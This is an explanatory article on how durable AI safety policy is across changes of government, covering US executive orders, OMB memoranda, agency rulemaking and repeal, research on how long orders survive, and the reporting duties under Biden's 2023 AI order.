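# Durability of AI safety policy across changes of government

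## How a new government can undo a safety measure

AI safety policy consists of the laws, orders, public bodies and agreements through which governments try to keep AI from causing serious harm. Most of it is recent. Britain and the United States announced the first state institutes for testing AI models in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad US order on safe AI. Both countries have since had a change of government, defined here as a new head of government or a new majority, even if the same party stays in power.

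Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His administration kept the AI Safety Institute, the testing institute that the Commerce Department had founded alongside the order. In November 2026 the institute was still running, under its third name, as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. Neither the order nor the institute had a statute of its own when Trump arrived, so his administration could have ended both without asking Congress. Legal form therefore can't fully explain why it ended only the order.

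### Durability, and four ways to lose it

Durability is how long a measure stays in force and keeps doing what its makers set it up to do. It is separate from merit, since a bad rule can last for decades. The definition requires the measure to keep working because a government that dislikes it can stop it from working without repealing it.

Repeal is the most visible way for a new government to undo a safety measure, but there are others. Rescission is the formal cancellation of an order, rule or memorandum by the body entitled to issue it, and it leaves a dated public record. Reorientation keeps the body or measure but changes its mission, priorities or staff. The Department of Commerce did this in June 2025, when it renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new emphasis on helping American companies innovate.

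A measure can also lose its funding or staff while its mandate stays the same. In 2025, CIO Dive reported worries about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff. Departures reduce capacity immediately, whereas Congress may still refuse a proposed cut.

The last way is non-enforcement, where a measure remains law but officials don't apply it. A 2024 statute barred the video app TikTok from US app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld the statute, and on the same day he revoked the AI order, Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. He later extended the pause several times. Trump published those instructions, but if an agency quietly opens no cases or leaves vacancies unfilled, outsiders may not find out until much later.

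### The ladder of legal instruments

Rescission is the only route that the law closely regulates, and its difficulty depends on the type of measure. According to *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, which the Federation of American Scientists published before Trump's first term, a new president can cancel orders and guidance immediately, can repeal agency rules only slowly, and cannot repeal statutes without Congress. Voluntary agreements are easier to undo than any of these.

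**Voluntary agreements.** A company may promise a government agency that it will, for example, hand over a model for testing before its public release. No statute holds either party to such a promise. Either side can end the agreement, or the two can renegotiate it, within days and without public comment or a vote. When CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it added that the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Testing continued after the change of president, but on terms the new administration chose.

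Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies later undertook to hire auditors by the end of the year and wanted an independent oversight board to meet by 31 January 2027. A company that misses those dates breaks no law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, still sees some lasting effect, because voluntary commitments can shape what people come to expect as reasonable conduct, including from companies that never signed.

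**Executive orders.** An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. A valid order has the force of law and does not expire when its author leaves office. But a sitting president can revoke it for any reason by signing another, and the whole process can take a day. *Executive Orders*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service (Congress's nonpartisan research staff), says a president can do this "without delay and without consulting with the other branches of government".

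Three presidents in a row reversed their predecessor's policy on a minor labour rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces the rule from April 1992, when President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in January 2009, each within about a month of taking office.

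Congress can also cancel an executive order, but it seldom does. One study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. A president who supports an order will veto its repeal, and Congress can then enact the repeal only with two-thirds of both houses. Congress has little reason to act when the president opposes the order, because the president will revoke it personally.

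Revoking an order does not, however, revoke everything agencies did under it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) makes this point about the Biden order, and the text of the revocation supports it. Trump separately told two of his policy directors to review all actions taken under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. A new government therefore has to undo separately any body or rule that began under an order, using whatever procedure applies to it, so the testing institute could outlast the order it developed alongside.

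Creating a safety policy also takes much longer than revoking one. AzPHA (2026), a public health association in Arizona, gives the example of federal limits on research that might make germs more dangerous. Trump signed an order on this research in May 2025, and the White House released the government-wide policy under it fourteen months later, in July 2026. A successor could cancel that work in an afternoon, although agencies would still need time to change their internal procedures.

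**Budget office memoranda.** The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda on how agencies must operate, including how they may use AI. The director can replace a memorandum by signing a new one, with no public comment period. A memorandum is hardly more secure in law than an executive order, though it may be more durable if it is backed by a statute.

On 3 April 2025, ten weeks into the new presidency, OMB director Russell Vought cancelled Biden's main memorandum on agency use of AI and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025). According to a footnote in the new memorandum, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue such a document. The act left the director wide discretion over its contents, but he kept most of the old structure. Brookings found that agencies still had to appoint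 chief AI officers and to test high-impact systems before deployment, though the deadline for compliance moved from December 2024 to April 2026. This is the reverse of a reorientation, in which the document stays in force but much of its substance is lost.

**Agency rules.** Congress often passes a general law and leaves an agency to write the binding details. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency must usually publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones, publish a final rule and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. Bowers and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* that repeal generally requires the same steps. The agency must also be able to defend the repeal in court. It has to give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that contradict those reasons, and consider people who have seriously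 relied on the old rule.

Repealing a rule takes time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average to make, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The study is old and small, and it measured how long rules took to make, so it is only a rough guide to how long a repeal would take. Still, a president's four-year term could end before a slow repeal is finished.

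New administrations routinely freeze unfinished rules when they take office. An agency can also withdraw a final rule without public comment if the Federal Register, the government's official journal, has not yet published it. After publication, courts have generally treated even a delay as a change that needs the full rulemaking procedure.

Another shortcut is the "good cause" exception, which allows an agency to skip advance comment where it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In an April memorandum, the White House (2025) told agencies to use it to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations. Courts read the exception narrowly and sometimes strike down rules that relied on it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Agencies still use it often. They invoked it for about 71 percent of the major rules that they expedited over twelve years, according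 to Legis1's report on a September 2026 GAO audit. The audit also found that agencies partly made up for this by asking for comments afterwards on 99 percent of the interim final rules that GAO reviewed.

The fastest way to undo a safety measure is through Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each house can cancel a recent rule by passing a joint resolution, which then goes to the president for signature. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2015) notes that cancellation usually also bars the agency from issuing another rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law permits it. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group opposed to such cancellations, counted 15 of them and found that they took 48 days on average, though cancelling a rule on internet privacy took only 12. Carey and Davis (2021) could find only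 two rules that agencies had reissued after a cancellation.

A rule is therefore safer if the agency finishes it early in a presidency, because the full repeal procedure then protects it. If the agency finishes in the last months, and the other party then wins the White House and both houses of Congress, the new government can undo several years of work in seven weeks.

Only new legislation can repeal a statute, although a court may strike one down. Both houses of Congress must pass the repeal, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must agree to end debate on most bills before a vote, and a new majority seldom has 60 seats. Repeal therefore usually needs votes from the party out of power, and it may take years or never happen.

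Codifying an existing policy or body, which means writing it into a statute, makes it harder for a new president to undo. Congress codified sanctions on Russia that had begun as executive orders, so a president who wants to end them must now follow the procedure in the statute and meet any conditions in it. The same limit applied in September 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their documents. Agencies began to change their wording, but the definition of artificial intelligence in federal law did not change because, as Arnold & Porter point out, only Congress can change it.

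The ladder shows how hard a measure is to rescind, but little else about its durability. The TikTok law was on the highest rung, yet the president suspended its effect with an executive order. A statute protects best when it names a specific duty, funds it, and gives someone outside the executive standing to sue if officials ignore it. A vague statute, like the one requiring a memorandum on AI, leaves most of the substance to the next government.

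### Parliamentary systems

Several of these obstacles are peculiar to the United States. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the prime minister normally leads the party that controls the lower house, so a government that wants to repeal a law usually has the votes, though minority and coalition governments have to bargain for them. Britain has no presidential veto or 60-vote threshold. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them for good. Parliament can also act very quickly in an emergency, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week. One Parliament cannot bind the next. A British statute is still harder to undo than a minister's decision, but the difference is smaller than in the United States, at least while one party has a secure majority.

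A prime minister can also be replaced without a general election if the governing party changes its leader. Britain went from Boris Johnson to Liz Truss to Rishi Sunak, all Conservatives, within two months in 2022, and held no general election until 2024. Each time this happens, the new government can reverse measures that rest on a minister's decision.

### Three tests of survival

A list of the measures still legally in force would be easy to compile but quite misleading, because a measure can remain in force without being carried out. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order that provided for a Legal Examining Unit in the civil service, and in 2009 Congress was still forbidding any spending on that unit. In his first week in office, President Obama signed an order to begin closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open in 2024.

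An example in AI policy is the consortium that NIST created in 2024 as a companion to the testing institute. It grew to about 280 member organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments before May 2026, when NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and changed its scope. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the consortium had done anything in its first two years.

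Checking whether a safety measure is in force, has money and staff, and still serves its original purpose will reveal most of what a purely legal record would miss.

Published documents usually give a clear answer to the first question. Answering the second requires budgets, staff numbers and the names of people in charge, which governments release unevenly. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that a director appointed to the US institute in April 2026 resigned after three months, and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three more senior officials would move to the White House. It is hard to judge from a staff list whether that would weaken the institute or bring it closer to power.

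The third test needs the most judgement, because a body can keep its original task while taking on others that work against it. NIST's list of the institute's current tasks includes both evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Applying the test means comparing a body's founding tasks with its current ones to see which founding tasks it still does, how many people do them, and what power they have to act on the results.

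## How long past orders, laws and agencies have lasted

Most political science research on how long presidential orders last applies only the first test of survival, whether a measure is still in force. By that test, American executive orders are more durable than their reputation suggests, since about three quarters of those in the largest dataset have never been revoked. Anyone relying on the averages in early 2024 would have expected the AI order to remain in force after the president who issued it left office.

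### What leads a president to revoke an order

Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) is one of the few attempts to explain why some executive orders outlast others. Thrower studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate a patient's risk of dying at a given time, provided the patient has lived that long. In her study, the event corresponding to death is a president's formal revocation of an order.

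Her theory separates an order's features at signing from the later political climate. The features at signing include whether the president signed it under divided government, when the other party controls one or both houses of Congress, and whether it relies on a statute passed within the preceding year. The later climate includes the ideological distance between the signer and the sitting president, the sitting president's popularity, and whether an election is near. She also controlled for the order's length and press coverage, and for war and inflation.

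Thrower found that executive orders lasted longer when they had recent statutory backing, dealt with foreign policy or were signed under divided government. Orders were more at risk when the sitting president was politically further from the one who had signed them. Thrower argues that a president who expects a hostile Congress to retaliate writes a more moderate order, which gives a successor less reason to cancel it. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she also says that orders written under divided government are of higher quality and have wider consensus behind them. She adds that Andrew Rudalevige, who studies how the White House drafts orders, found preliminary evidence that longer deliberation among agencies also helps orders last.

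Presidents under divided government are more likely to use memoranda and other less visible instruments in place of executive orders, according to *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism*, which covers 1946 to 2020. If they move their most provocative policies into memoranda, the remaining executive orders will look durable partly because they exclude those policies.

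The manuscript *Between Two Fires* extends this work to amendments. It covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013, of which presidents revoked 32.9 percent and substantively amended another 11.2 percent. In an average year, an order had about a 1.1 percent chance of revocation. The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower when the sitting president faced divided government than when the president's party controlled Congress. They were 83 percent lower when public disapproval of the president stood at 46 percent than when it stood at 28 percent. Presidents are therefore more likely to revoke orders when they are popular and their party controls Congress, as is often the case in the first months of a term.

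New presidents do revoke their predecessors' orders, though until 2025 they did so sparingly. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in his first year, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. The political scientist James Pfiffner found that the yearly average of reversals "did not differ much" after the presidency changed parties, according to George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017). However, a count of reversals can hide a partisan pattern because presidents also cancel old orders as housekeeping. Tracking each order separately better shows the effect of a change of party.

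### Orders whose results a successor cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts* (2024), followed nearly 6,500 orders that presidents issued between 1937 and 18 January 2021. They examined whether an order lasts longer when revoking it would not undo its effects, a property they call outcome immutability. For example, a government cannot easily get back a building it has sold, and it cannot make information secret again once the public has read it. A new president gains less from revoking such an order, although doing so may still please supporters.

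Lowande and Poznansky counted an order as hard to reverse if it directly released assets or staff that the government could not recover, physically moved or altered property, or assigned assets or staff to a specific purpose. Military construction and setting aside public land as a wildlife refuge both qualify. An order that creates a task force, delegates a duty to a cabinet secretary or asks for recommendations does not, even if it eventually leads to something permanent. They sorted about 63 percent of the orders automatically, by searching the titles for certain phrases, and read the other 2,429 themselves without seeing the date or the president's name. In a test on 200 orders, the two agreed on 88.5 percent.

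About 41 percent of the orders fell into the hard-to-reverse group. Presidents had never revoked about 74 percent of the orders, excluding ceremonial ones such as those creating medals. They had revoked 30 percent of the reversible orders and 21 percent of the hard-to-reverse ones. The hard-to-reverse orders tended to score higher than the rest on a separate scale of importance, which covers 3,512 of the orders, so triviality does not seem to explain why presidents revoked them less often.

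Those figures count revocations at any later date, including routine cleanup decades afterwards. To isolate political reversals, Lowande and Poznansky also estimated the chance that an order would be revoked during the next full presidential term, which averaged 11 percent. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher under a president of the opposing party, and about 3 points higher for orders issued under unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress. Both effects came mainly from reversible orders. For hard-to-reverse orders, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether politics mattered. The effect of a change of party did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there is only weak evidence that hard-to-reverse outcomes reduce it.

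Mass revocations can distort estimates of how long executive orders last. In 1986 President Reagan signed a single order that revoked more than 360 others, which his White House called "obsolete or inactive". These made up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. A statistical model counts each as a separate political reversal, and Thrower's main effects weakened when she left Reagan's order out.

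The results from survival models were also unstable. When Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in Thrower's dataset, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president, her main results generally held. But by adding or removing control variables, they could make most of the political effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because the models treat each order's fate as independent, but presidents often revoke many orders at once, and revoking an order also revokes its amendments. The effect of disagreement between the issuing and sitting presidents was the most robust. The finding that orders issued under divided government last longer is less certain than Thrower's article alone would suggest, although it also appears in the simpler next-term model.

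### In force, and in effect

None of these datasets records whether an order still had any effect. The 360 orders Reagan revoked in 1986 were legally in force until then, but most had long since served their purpose. Lowande and Poznansky assume that officials carried out each order as written, because they could not observe the results of thousands of orders. Lowande's later book *False Front* gives reason for caution about that assumption. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the book argues that presidents often use executive action to claim credit rather than to change policy substantively.

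A policy's effects can also outlast its legal text. In 2015 President Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other surplus military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the amount of such equipment in circulation did not generally rise. The Defense Department had scrapped much of the returned equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard blew up old armoured vehicles in target practice. Police forces were also reluctant to pay for shipping again when the next president might recall the equipment.

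Obama had faced the same obstacle at Guantánamo Bay. About 240 detainees remained there when he ordered the prison closed within a year. The Bush administration had gathered little evidence usable in court, and some of it came from coercive interrogation, so trials were legally risky. The Senate voted 90 to 6 against moving detainees to American soil, and Congress then restricted the money for transfers.

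The missing evidence was a hard-to-reverse outcome, while the opposition in Congress was policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or opponents who then affect its survival. The two often occur together but work differently. If a president leases an area of seabed for drilling, the oil that companies extract cannot be put back, however unpopular the lease becomes. The companies also have money at stake and will lobby against cancellation, while nearby homeowners may organise to demand it. Feedback can therefore shorten a policy's life as well as lengthen it.

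Feedback can protect a policy from a determined president, as it did with the declassification of government documents. In 1982 Reagan ended automatic deadlines for declassifying documents. Releases fell from about 33 million pages a year under Carter to around 10 million, but did not stop. An oversight office set up by earlier presidents published regular figures, and historians and journalists who had come to rely on those figures raised the alarm. Lowande and Poznansky point out that the office had no power to compel anyone.

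### Applying the averages to the AI order

Biden signed the 2023 AI order under divided government, with Republicans holding the House of Representatives. An opposing president, whose party controlled both houses, succeeded him. It would be too crude to estimate 12.5 percent by adding 4.5 points to the 11 percent average for the opposing successor and subtracting 3 for divided government at signing. The average already includes many orders that faced an opposing successor, and the two conditions interact.

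Lowande and Poznansky's published coefficients allow a better calculation. Their simplest model, which has no control variables, uses log-odds, so separate influences can be added. A reversible order signed under unified government, followed by a president of the same party who also controls Congress, starts at −2.395. Divided government at signing adds 0.518, an opposing successor adds 1.455, and the combination of the two subtracts 0.979. The total for an order with both is −1.401, or odds of about 0.246 to 1, a probability of about 20 percent. The same arithmetic gives the other cases in which the incoming president's party controls Congress.

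| Reversible order issued under | Next president from the same party | Next president from the opposing party |
|---|---|---|
| Unified government | 8% | 28% |
| Divided government | 13% | 20% |

Based on these numbers, the AI order had about an 80 percent chance of remaining formally in force through the next term. If it counted as hard to reverse, the risk of it losing force would fall to roughly 10 percent, although the estimates behind that figure are very imprecise.

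Trump revoked the AI order on his first day. One revocation cannot refute a 20 percent forecast, since events with that probability are common. The greater problem is that the forecast describes an average order, and the AI order differed from the average in ways that affect the risk of revocation. Many orders in the dataset cover pay scales, land boundaries and the internal rules of departments, which few successors have reason to look at. *Between Two Fires* found that salient and complex orders were more likely to be changed, and the AI order was both. The next-term model also has no variable for whether the incoming president objected to a particular order.

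The AI order also mostly directed agencies to write guidance, prepare reports and propose rules, the kind of work that Lowande and Poznansky classify as reversible. They classify fewer than one in ten of the 104 technology orders in their data as hard to reverse, compared with almost three quarters of those on transport. Some of what agencies did under the AI order, such as publishing reports, was harder to reverse, but the classification covers only what an order does directly.

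Presidents can also change how they behave. The data end in January 2021, after decades in which a new president typically revoked a few dozen inherited orders at most in the first year. No one could have predicted from an average of earlier presidents that Trump would revoke 78 measures together, including the AI order. Dozens of the others were on unrelated subjects, so it is hard to say how much of the AI order's risk of revocation came from its own content.

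### Laws, programmes and agencies

Laws, spending programmes and agencies also end or change when political control changes, and researchers have measured their survival in different ways. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied when Congress amends major statutes. They argue that Congress is more likely to amend complex laws, because legislators cannot foresee all their effects, and divisive laws, because their opponents may later have the votes to reopen them. A statute can therefore remain in force for decades while Congress rewrites much of it.

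Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to be cut back or ended when the party balance in Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it. The programmes had statutory authority throughout but still depended on Congress for funding.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) examined US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 percent had been terminated, despite agencies' reputation for permanence. Political turnover raised the risk, particularly when the new president was unsympathetic to the agency.

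These numbers do not show that agencies are more fragile than executive orders, because an obsolete order costs nothing to leave in place and thousands remain legally in force with no effect. An agency needs money, staff and offices every year, and someone will notice if it has nothing to do. An agency's survival is therefore better evidence of continued activity than an order's, although its mission may have changed.

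### Do laws last because they are laws?

Laws last longer than executive orders, and one apparent reason is that they are harder to repeal. David Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* (2025) suggests another, which is that the groups behind laws tend to have more powerful allies. A group with powerful allies can get Congress to pass a law, and it will probably still have powerful allies when a hostile government takes office. A weaker group settles for an executive order and may later be too weak to defend it. On this account, laws would outlast orders even if both were equally easy to repeal.

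His formal model has two stages. Policy lies on a line from left to right, with existing policy at zero. In the first stage, a left-leaning president faces a right-leaning Congress. One interest group wants policy to move left and another wants it to move right, and each spends its budget pulling both the president and Congress towards its own position. Congress then decides whether to pass a law. If it does not, the president can move policy alone, but only by a fixed distance. The left-leaning group gets a law only if it can pull Congress further left than the president could move policy alone.

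In the second stage, the right controls both the presidency and Congress. The groups spend again, but the first-stage policy has increased the budgets of groups that gained from it and reduced the budgets of those that lost. How much the budgets change depends on the strength of policy feedback.

In Foster's numerical illustration of the model, Congress prefers a policy at 1 and the first president prefers one at −1. Acting alone, the president can move policy by at most half a unit, and the right-leaning group has a strength of 2. If the left-leaning group has a strength of 3, its advantage of 1 pulls Congress from 1 to 0. That is not far enough for a law, so the president issues an order that moves policy to −0.5.

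Without feedback, the balance between the groups is the same in the second stage. The new government also starts at 1, the same pressure pulls it to 0, and the order's effect disappears. If each unit of policy gain instead adds one unit to the winner's budget and takes one from the loser's, the half-unit gain raises the left-leaning group's budget to 3.5 and cuts its rival's to 1.5. Its advantage of 2 then pulls the new government from 1 to −1. The order has survived a hostile president and Congress, and policy has moved further in the direction it set.

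Foster proves that laws always persist in this model, while executive action persists only if feedback is strong enough. The result for laws depends on the assumption that a policy strengthens its beneficiaries. In an extension that allows for backlash, a law persists only while feedback remains positive. The model shows that laws could outlast orders even without legal barriers to repeal. Those barriers can still matter, since the 60-vote threshold in the Senate gives a weakened group some protection that an executive order would not.

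It also offers a second explanation for Thrower's finding on divided government. A president who cannot get laws through Congress has to choose which policies to pursue alone, and may pick those most likely to build a constituency. The resulting orders would last because they benefit groups that support them, whether or not their content is moderate.

Foster's main example is cannabis. Beginning in 2009, Obama's Justice Department issued memoranda telling federal prosecutors to leave state-approved cannabis businesses largely alone. A legal industry grew up, paid taxes and began to lobby. Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the memoranda in January 2018. In response, Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, blocked Justice Department nominees until April, when he received a promise that the department would not interfere with his state's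 industry. As of January 2020, the department did not appear to have resumed enforcement against businesses that the memoranda had protected.

One well-chosen case is not enough to establish how common this is. State voters were legalising cannabis at the same time, so federal restraint was only part of the cause. The ban on foreign aid to organisations that provide or promote abortion is a counterexample: Democratic presidents have repeatedly lifted it and Republican presidents have repeatedly restored it. Cannabis businesses also had more than eight years between the first memorandum and its rescission, whereas the AI order was in force for less than fifteen months, hardly long enough for an industry to grow up around it.

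Enactment itself seems to help a policy last, apart from the strength of the coalition behind it. Freitas-Groff's *Persistence in Policy* compares US state referendums since 1900 that narrowly passed with others that narrowly failed. Support was almost equal in the two groups, so it can explain little of the difference in what followed. Narrow passage raised the chance that the policy would be in force decades later by more than 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff attributes this effect mainly to declining attention. After the vote, people move on to other subjects, and few politicians reopen the question. A measure that remains in dispute is much less protected, especially if one person can revoke it with a signature.

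## 2023 and 2024: AI safety policy built by executive action

Trump signed two executive orders on AI during his first term, before Biden's order of 2023. Both were still in force in July 2025, after Biden's presidency had ended. Biden's 2023 order had the same legal form, but by then it had been revoked.

### The orders of 2019 and 2020

Executive Order 13859, which Trump signed in February 2019, required agencies that carry out or fund research to treat AI as a priority and reflect this in their budget proposals, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI. Its principles, as listed by the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, include that federal AI should be lawful, accurate, safe, understandable and regularly monitored. The order also required agencies to compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

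Biden revoked many of Trump's orders in his first weeks but left these two in place, and in 2023 he built on the second. His order gave agencies' new chief AI officers duties that Trump had created in 2020, and it directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to update the instructions for the inventories. Congress had already made the inventory a statutory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists six executive orders that imposed AI duties on agencies as of July 2025, including the yearly inventory. Trump signed all six, including the two from his first term.

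They survived partly because they contained little that a Democratic president would object to, and partly because agencies often did not carry them out, so keeping them took almost no effort. In a Stanford white paper of December 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho found a "high prevalence of non-implementation" and blamed a lack of leadership and resources. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the AI plans it required. A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the government still had no general guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, although the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it. The report made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by July 2025.

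The two orders therefore meet the first test of survival, being in force, much more clearly than the second, having money and staff.

### The companies' promises of July 2023

The Biden administration first tried to influence the most capable models through voluntary commitments, which had no legal force. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

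The commitments mostly covered future models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress passed no such law, so the commitments, which the White House had presented as a step toward regulation, became the main statement of what American developers owed the public before releasing a model.

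### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it concerns privacy, jobs, civil rights and government hiring. The part that most directly compelled AI developers to act rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

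Biden used the act to have the commerce secretary require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself.

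Nobody can be sure what a model can do before it is trained, so the order based its reporting rules on the amount of computation until the department set other criteria. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if it trained the model mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Running at that maximum, a cluster would reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for models in about 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum, and at 40 percent the cluster would take about 29 days.

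These duties only required companies to inform the government. A company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model, because neither the order nor the act gave the Commerce Department the power to license AI.

Even the duty to inform needed some legal argument. The act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department argued that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know which advanced models existed and how reliable and secure they were. That argument covers reliability and theft well enough, but a test of whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen less obviously measures industrial capacity.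 The department answered that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use these models.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which tracked the order line by line, still classed the requirement as "in progress" that June. HAI noted that the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and that companies, lobbyists and members of Congress were pushing back.

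### A reporting rule that never became final

The order required continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide, so on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the government of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that it was conducting or planned within six months, and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. The bureau kept the order's computing-speed threshold for clusters but proposed raising the connection-speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey.

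The reporting burden was small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The bureau acknowledged that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, 25 days before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. The department had not finalised it when Biden left office. Even if it had, the next Congress could have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which applied to rules that agencies had finished since August 2024.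 The bureau published its proposal after that cutoff.

Biden ordered the department to propose a second rule, which would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models on the companies' computers. The rule relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers during declared emergencies. The department published a draft on schedule in January 2024, but never issued a final rule on these reports either.

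### NIST's guidance and the budget office's memoranda

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on generative AI, secure software development and red-team testing, and to start work on ways of measuring dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department founded the US institute to support this work. NIST published drafts in April 2024 and, on the July deadline, final companions to its two existing frameworks, one on managing AI risks and one on secure software. The guidance was voluntary, but it could remain useful without the order, and a company that had built its testing procedures around a NIST document had no reason to discard them when the president changed.

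The strongest obligations fell on the government itself. In March 2024, OMB issued Memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Under the order, these safeguards could include assessing data quality, monitoring systems after deployment, and letting people appeal to a human. M-24-18, issued in September 2024, extended the approach to AI that agencies bought. It could affect companies through their contracts, but only if they wanted to sell to the government.

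The AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act gave OMB statutory support for this work. Congress had passed the second act ten months before Biden signed his order, so this part of the order had the recent statutory backing that Thrower associates with longer survival. The developer reports, by contrast, relied on a 73-year-old law written for another purpose.

Biden left the independent regulatory agencies out of the order's binding instructions. For instance, he only encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to act against AI-generated robocalls.

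### How much agencies had carried out

The best independent evidence covers the order's first eight months. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* divides the order into 150 requirements. At 90 days, the White House claimed to have completed all 21 that were due. Stanford HAI (2024) could confirm 11 and classed another eight as in progress.

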